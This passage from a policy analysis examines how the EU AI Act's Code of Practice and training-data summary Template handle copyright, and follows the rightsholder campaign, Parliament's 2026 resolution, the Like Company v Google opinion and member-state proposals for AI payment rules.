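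The final Code commits signatories to publish which crawlers they use and how they identify and respect opt-outs, but publishing even a summary of their copyright policy is optional. COMMUNIA's claim that the Code abandoned all commitments to public disclosure is therefore right about the copyright policy but wrong about crawlers. The drafters also dropped a commitment in the first draft for signatories to give the AI Office, on request, information about data sources and authorisations to use protected works. Officials could have used that information to compare what a company had licensed with what it had used.

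### The campaign against the drafts

National bodies lobbied their own governments as well as Brussels. On 20 March 2025, four days before a meeting of the AI Board, the Irish Recorded Music Association wrote to two Irish officials about the third draft, according to its return on Ireland's lobbying register, Lobbying.ie. On 31 March it sent officials the international coalition's statement against the draft. The return does not show how the officials responded.

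The coalition had issued that statement, STM's *Joint statement on the third draft of the EU AI Act’s GPAI*, on 28 March. It said that "No Code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft", and objected to the repeated phrase "reasonable efforts", the preference for robots.txt and a complaints process with no duty to resolve complaints. *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack ‘fundamentally flawed’ plan* (Meyer, 2025) reported that the Commission called the draft a compromise and said it would judge the final version. Rejecting the Code outright was risky for the rightsholders, because without one Article 53 would still have required a copyright policy, but each developer would have had more freedom to decide what that meant.

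On 12 May, Creativity Works!, a coalition whose members include film studios, book publishers and football leagues, asked Parliament and the national governments to intervene. Its letter, *Creative & cultural sectors signal profound concerns and call on co-legislators* (2025), also criticised the thresholds in the AI Office's plan for the Template. The plan would have made providers name the top 10 per cent of internet domains and any dataset that made up more than 5 per cent of the training data. The coalition argued that a provider could split a dataset into smaller parts to stay below the threshold, and that such a rule would not have exposed the use of Books3, a dataset of pirated books.

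The campaign was most visible on 20 May, when rightsholders launched "Stay True to the Act" at an event in the European Parliament. ABBA's Björn Ulvaeus, the president of CISAC, spoke there and at a hearing of the Parliament's culture committee. He and three other authors also met the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, and the culture commissioner, Glenn Micallef, according to GESAC's *2025 Annual Report*. According to Publishers Weekly, Anne-Sylvie Bameule, who runs the French publisher Actes Sud, said at the event that "fake AI transparency" would let companies go on stealing books. That week, German organisers announced that 10,000 people had signed an open letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology.

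Ulvaeus and representatives of GESAC and CISAC met Virkkunen on 23 July. The Code had been published nearly two weeks earlier and the Template appeared the day after the meeting, so the meeting can hardly have changed either. GESAC's account suggests that the delegation was already thinking about future policy.

Several commitments on points the coalition had raised became firmer between March and July. The campaign probably helped, although COMMUNIA had also pressed for the change on opt-outs.

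### What the Template requires

The form covers every stage of training. The table follows the order of its sections.

| Section of the form | What the provider discloses |
|---|---|
| General information | The provider, the model, the types of content and the size of the data in broad ranges |
| Public datasets | The names of large datasets, and a description of the rest |
| Licensed data | Whether it has licences from rightsholders, and for what types of content |
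| Other private datasets | Names if the datasets are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Scraped web content | Crawlers and their behaviour, collection period, types of source and leading domains |
| User data | Basic information on data from the provider's own products |
| Synthetic data | The AI models that generated it |
| Data processing | Measures to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content |

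The template's size ranges are too wide to reveal much. For text, the middle range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of the public data of its type, such as text or images, that the provider used. For scraped content, providers must name the top 10 per cent of domains by volume. SMEs may name the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

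A large developer that trained a model on text from 5 million web domains would have to name 500,000 of them, while an SME would have to name only 1,000. A small news site that ranks 900,000th by volume would not appear on either list, even if the developer had copied every article. The Commission recommends that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped an unlisted domain, but providers may refuse.

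A news site that ranks 300,000th will appear on the large developer's list. Its owner then learns that the developer used its content, and which crawlers the developer ran and when. But if the site opted out in March 2024 and the form gives a collection period of January 2023 to June 2025, the owner cannot tell from the form whether the developer copied the articles before or after the opt-out. The site's server logs might show this, if the owner has kept them and the crawler identified itself.

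A novelist will usually learn less, because the form does not list individual works. If the same developer used 10 terabytes of text from public datasets, including a 100-gigabyte collection of pirated books with her novel in it, the collection would be 1 per cent of the total and the developer would not have to name it. With only 2 terabytes of public text, the same collection would be 5 per cent and the developer would have to name it. A developer that uses more public text can therefore leave larger collections of books unnamed. Even if the developer names the collection, the novelist must still find a copy or an index to see whether her book is there.

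Her publisher may instead have licensed the novel. The Commission justifies requiring little disclosure about licensed data by pointing out that the rightsholders are parties to the licences. The publisher is a party, but an author who signed a broad contract years ago may not know about the deal and would not learn of it from the form.

Listing domain names can also hide individual creators. Developers enter only the main part of a web address on the form, such as "example.com", so a platform with a million bloggers appears as a single entry. But a small share of sites probably holds most of the web's text, so the top 10 per cent of domains may account for much more than 10 per cent of what a developer scraped. The list is therefore most useful to large publishers with their own sites and to anyone looking for a big pirate library.

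### Did the Commission betray the Act?

On 30 July the coalition rejected the whole package in IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which had 40 signatories. They wrote that the Commission had largely ignored the people Article 53 was meant to protect, for the sole benefit of AI companies. They asked the Commission to revisit the package and urged Parliament and the member states to challenge how it had been drawn up.

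The Commission bases its case mainly on the word "summary". It argues in its notice that naming individual works would go beyond Article 53, and that it had to balance rightsholders' interests against trade secrets. The wording of the Act largely supports this position. The AI Office also required a list of web domains, which goes beyond the example given in Recital 107.

The rightsholders have a stronger argument about the recital's purpose, which is to help them enforce their rights. The form does little to help when most novelists cannot use it to find out whether a developer used their books. The French task force had shown that a more demanding reading was at least arguable. Still, "betrayal" is too strong, because the Act never promised a list of works. The statement also omits the improvements since March. GESAC concedes in its annual report that the final Code avoided "some earlier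 errors" and that the Template included "minimal improvements". For example, the final dataset threshold was 3 per cent instead of 5, although the two percentages may be of different totals.

The Commission's Guidelines set out which models and companies the rules cover. GESAC also complained that their exemptions and interpretations would exclude many generative AI providers. As a rule of thumb, the Guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. A model that generates only instrumental music could fall outside this test however many recordings its developer had copied, which is a serious gap for composers.

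Creators' groups also said the rules came too late for works already scraped. Marc du Moulin, ECSA's secretary general, called that material "a free lunch" for AI companies, Desmarais reports in *EU’s AI Act doesn’t do enough to protect artists’ copyright*. GESAC's general manager said members had written to AI companies about licences and received no answer. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Act left copyright law unchanged and that rightsholders could settle infringements privately with the companies.

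### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI signed the Code, including its copyright chapter. Google signed despite its concern that the rules might depart from EU copyright law or expose trade secrets. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions overreach.

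Article 53 still applies to Meta and xAI, which must show in some other way that they have an adequate copyright policy. They must also complete the Template, whether or not they sign the Code. The chapter states that following the Code does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so rightsholders can still sue the companies that signed.

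## The campaign for new copyright legislation after July 2025

When forty organisations rejected the Code and the Template on 30 July 2025, some of them were already considering options beyond the AI Act. GESAC, which had commented on every draft of the Code, writes in its annual report that it began asking for dedicated legislation because the AI Office and other policymakers refused to address creators' copyright problems through the Act.

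The Act also could not provide some of what rightsholders wanted. Article 53 sets duties that the AI Office supervises, but it gives songwriters no claim to payment and leaves the TDM exception unchanged. Only copyright law could change either, and the Copyright Directive was due for review from June 2026. GESAC asked for a separate copyright instrument, which could avoid reopening the rest of the Directive.

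The campaign carried over four demands that the Act had not met: itemised disclosure, a presumption of use, payment, and the application of EU copyright law to every model sold in the EU. GESAC also wanted action against AI output that replaces human work in the market. GESAC's listed priorities do not include consent before training, which writers' and performers' groups had put first in 2023.

### Parliament's resolution

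Parliament took up the demands in an own-initiative report led by Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group. In May 2025 he had co-sponsored the rightsholders' "Stay True to the Act" event with Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act. Voss presented his draft in June, and by September members had tabled 370 amendments. GESAC said many of them reflected its priorities.

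The legal affairs committee adopted the report on 28 January 2026. The full Parliament adopted it on 10 March by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. The resolution is not binding, and only the Commission can propose the law that Parliament wants.

The preamble of the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) contains the disclosure wording that rightsholders had sought since 2023, an "itemised list identifying each item of copyright-protected content used for training", but the numbered requests do not. There, Parliament asks for source documentation to go to a trusted intermediary, such as the EU's intellectual property office (EUIPO), and for further work on the Template. The press release overstates what members asked the Commission to do by presenting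 the list as a straightforward demand.

Under the preamble, the intermediary would tell rightsholders when a developer had used their work. France had also wanted an intermediary, but one that passed rightsholders' requests to developers. Parliament's version would suit a novelist better, since she would not first need to suspect that a developer had used her work. Someone would still have to work out who owns each work.

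Parliament's numbered requests include the presumption of use, which would apply to any provider that had not fully met the transparency duties. Parliament's version covers retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches web pages to answer a question, as well as the training data covered by the 2023 version. A provider that lost in court would pay the rightsholder's reasonable costs, which could determine whether a novelist can afford to sue.

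This presumption could apply much more widely than its wording suggests. If the duties included an itemised list, and Quintais was right that nobody can compile one, no provider could fully comply and the presumption would apply to all of them. Even then, a novelist who had never opted out might still lose the case after winning on the question of use, because the TDM exception would cover the copying if the developer had lawful access.

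Parliament rejected a flat-fee global licence. It prefers voluntary collective licences for each sector at negotiated prices, and asks the Commission to examine whether providers could pay immediately for past use. The resolution keeps the opt-out system for training, perhaps with a list of opt-outs run by the EUIPO. It calls for express consent to uses beyond training, such as retrieval, mainly with the press in mind.

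Parliament's boldest proposal was to apply EU copyright law to any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, and to bar models that infringe it. Recital 106 of the AI Act had taken a similar position, but a resolution cannot change how courts treat copying done in California. Parliament acknowledges in the resolution's preamble that international law limits how far the EU can go.

The resolution is also ambiguous about whether a new law is needed. In one paragraph, Parliament calls current copyright law insufficient and asks for an additional legal framework. In another, it tells the Commission to assess the existing rules "without presupposing the need for legislative revision". GESAC welcomed the resolution as a call for targeted legislation, which is a fair reading of only the first of these paragraphs. Parliament also welcomed the "direction of travel" in the Code's copyright chapter,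 which the coalition had rejected the previous summer.

### Enforcement of the 2025 texts

The Code and the Template continued to apply while Parliament debated. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to demand information from GPAI providers, evaluate their models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act gave providers until August 2027 to bring into line models placed on the market before August 2025, so many older models did not need a training summary straight away. It is unclear how many providers have published summaries for newer models, or whether the AI Office has used its powers against any that have not.

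### Like Company v Google

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. The company's example is an article about a singer who hoped to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*). When a user asked Gemini for a summary, the answer described a pool and its dimensions, which the article had never mentioned. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right over the online use of press publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles. The Budapest court sent the Court of Justice four questions, two of them about training.

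Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers the two training questions hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also considers that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the publishers' right would not apply even if Google had trained on the articles. A presumption of use might have supplied the missing evidence, but it would not have made training an "online use".

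Szpunar answered the questions anyway, for completeness. He thinks the TDM exception generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. In his view, this reading satisfies the three-step test, which limits copyright exceptions to special cases that do not conflict with normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm its owner. He warns that some of his views on hypothetical matters are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

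On his reading, the exception does not allow developers to copy from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or to get round technical protection (Cornelißen, 2026, *EuGH-Gutachten*). They must also respect machine-readable opt-outs, which include robots.txt and may include a reservation in a site's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it. This position on opt-outs is more generous to rightsholders than the Code, and could become more so as software gets better at reading ordinary prose.

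Szpunar points rightsholders to the AI Act's training summaries as a way to check whether developers respect opt-outs. The Template is poorly suited to this because it does not record when individual copies were made.

Publishers did better on chatbot answers. Szpunar would find an infringement where the chatbot bypassed a paywall or a block on scraping, or where its answer follows the article's wording so closely that the reader no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Like Company's own example probably fails this test, according to Rijo, but a newspaper with better examples could use the test without knowing anything about the training data.

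The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not issued a judgment by early December 2026. If the judges agree that the training questions are inadmissible, they need not rule on training. Developers could then cite a favourable opinion, and rightsholders could keep arguing that the law is unsettled.

### The Commission's consultation

The Commission's consultation on copyright opened on 29 September 2026, after a more general call for evidence earlier in the year. It closed on the day of Szpunar's opinion, so most respondents must have written without seeing it. According to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, the consultation covered AI, piracy of live events, payments to performers and music producers, and scientific research. The form, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation on a potential initiative for a better copyright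 environment*, has a section on AI imitations of performers, an issue that actors' and musicians' groups had raised in February 2023. Its title refers only to a "potential" initiative, so it did not commit the Commission to proposing one.

Standardised opt-outs have the widest support, though their backers want them for different reasons. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief for the Lisbon Council think tank, defends the opt-out system against both prior consent and a presumption of use, and asks for standardised, machine-readable reservations. Meta, which had refused to sign the Code, paid for the research (as disclosed in the brief's first footnote), and the conclusions favour its interests.

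Biga argues that no rule can maximise both access to data and payment for it, so lawmakers have to choose how much of AI's economic benefit to give up for creators. He adds that copyright still protects works against infringing output even where training is free. But that protection is of little use to an illustrator whose clients switch to AI pictures that compete with hers without copying them.

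The technology industry is wary of letting the EU design the opt-out system. In *Copyright & AI*, published on a blog run by the trade association CCIA, Wham (2026) opposes mandatory opt-out mechanisms that he considers ineffective and prefers international standards. Cornelißen reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft voluntarily intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against AI training, although the signal does not cover retrieval.

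Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a list of points for the consultation, proposes a standard and an EU registry for opt-outs. A registry might help a songwriter whose lyrics are on fan pages, because she could register the song instead of a web address. Developers would then have to recognise her song wherever it appeared, which is much harder than reading a robots.txt file.

### Governments and collective payment

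Support among governments had been growing since Denmark chaired the Council in the second half of 2025. The Danish Presidency sent member states a questionnaire on licensing and AI and published a summary of the answers in December. According to GESAC, the summary showed more awareness of the limits of current law and increasing support for EU action, possibly including legislation on training transparency, the reach of EU law and payment for AI output. It also presented collective management as a possible part of the solution. GESAC is not a neutral source, since it had worked with Danish officials before the presidency began and coordinated its members' response to the questionnaire. Its own list of takeaways attributes openness to EU action to only "several" member states.

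A year later the support was public. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported on 17 November that eleven states wanted the Commission to propose legislation. Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*, counted fifteen states, including France, Poland and Spain, when culture ministers met in Brussels three days later. In December Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) put the number at thirteen and said the aim was to make AI companies pay creators. GESAC called the initiative an important signal, according to Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*.

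The exact number matters because a qualified majority in the Council requires at least fifteen states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Germany, France, Poland and Spain together account for just over half of that population. Germany and France had resisted binding rules on foundation models in 2023, but their support may be less of a reversal than it seems, because the call came from culture ministers and France's culture ministry had already sided with rightsholders that year. Economy and digital ministries may still object.

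In a position paper of 27 November, Germany also proposed charging for AI output that competes directly with human work, according to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026). Rightsholders who allow training would receive royalties through collecting societies, while those who opt out would negotiate their own licences. The position paper does not specify how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition.

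A charge on output would avoid the dispute's recurring problem of proof, because a developer would owe money whether or not anyone could show which books it had copied. Without itemised disclosure, a collecting society would have to divide the money using a proxy for actual use in training, such as sales or airplay, which would favour authors who are already successful. Writers who want to be asked first would keep the opt-out they have now, and would get a licence only if a developer chose to negotiate.

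Creative Commons also suggests a levy on AI companies, but the proceeds would go to a fund for openly available information, and individual rightsholders would have no right to payment. Most of the novelists and songwriters in this campaign might therefore receive nothing.
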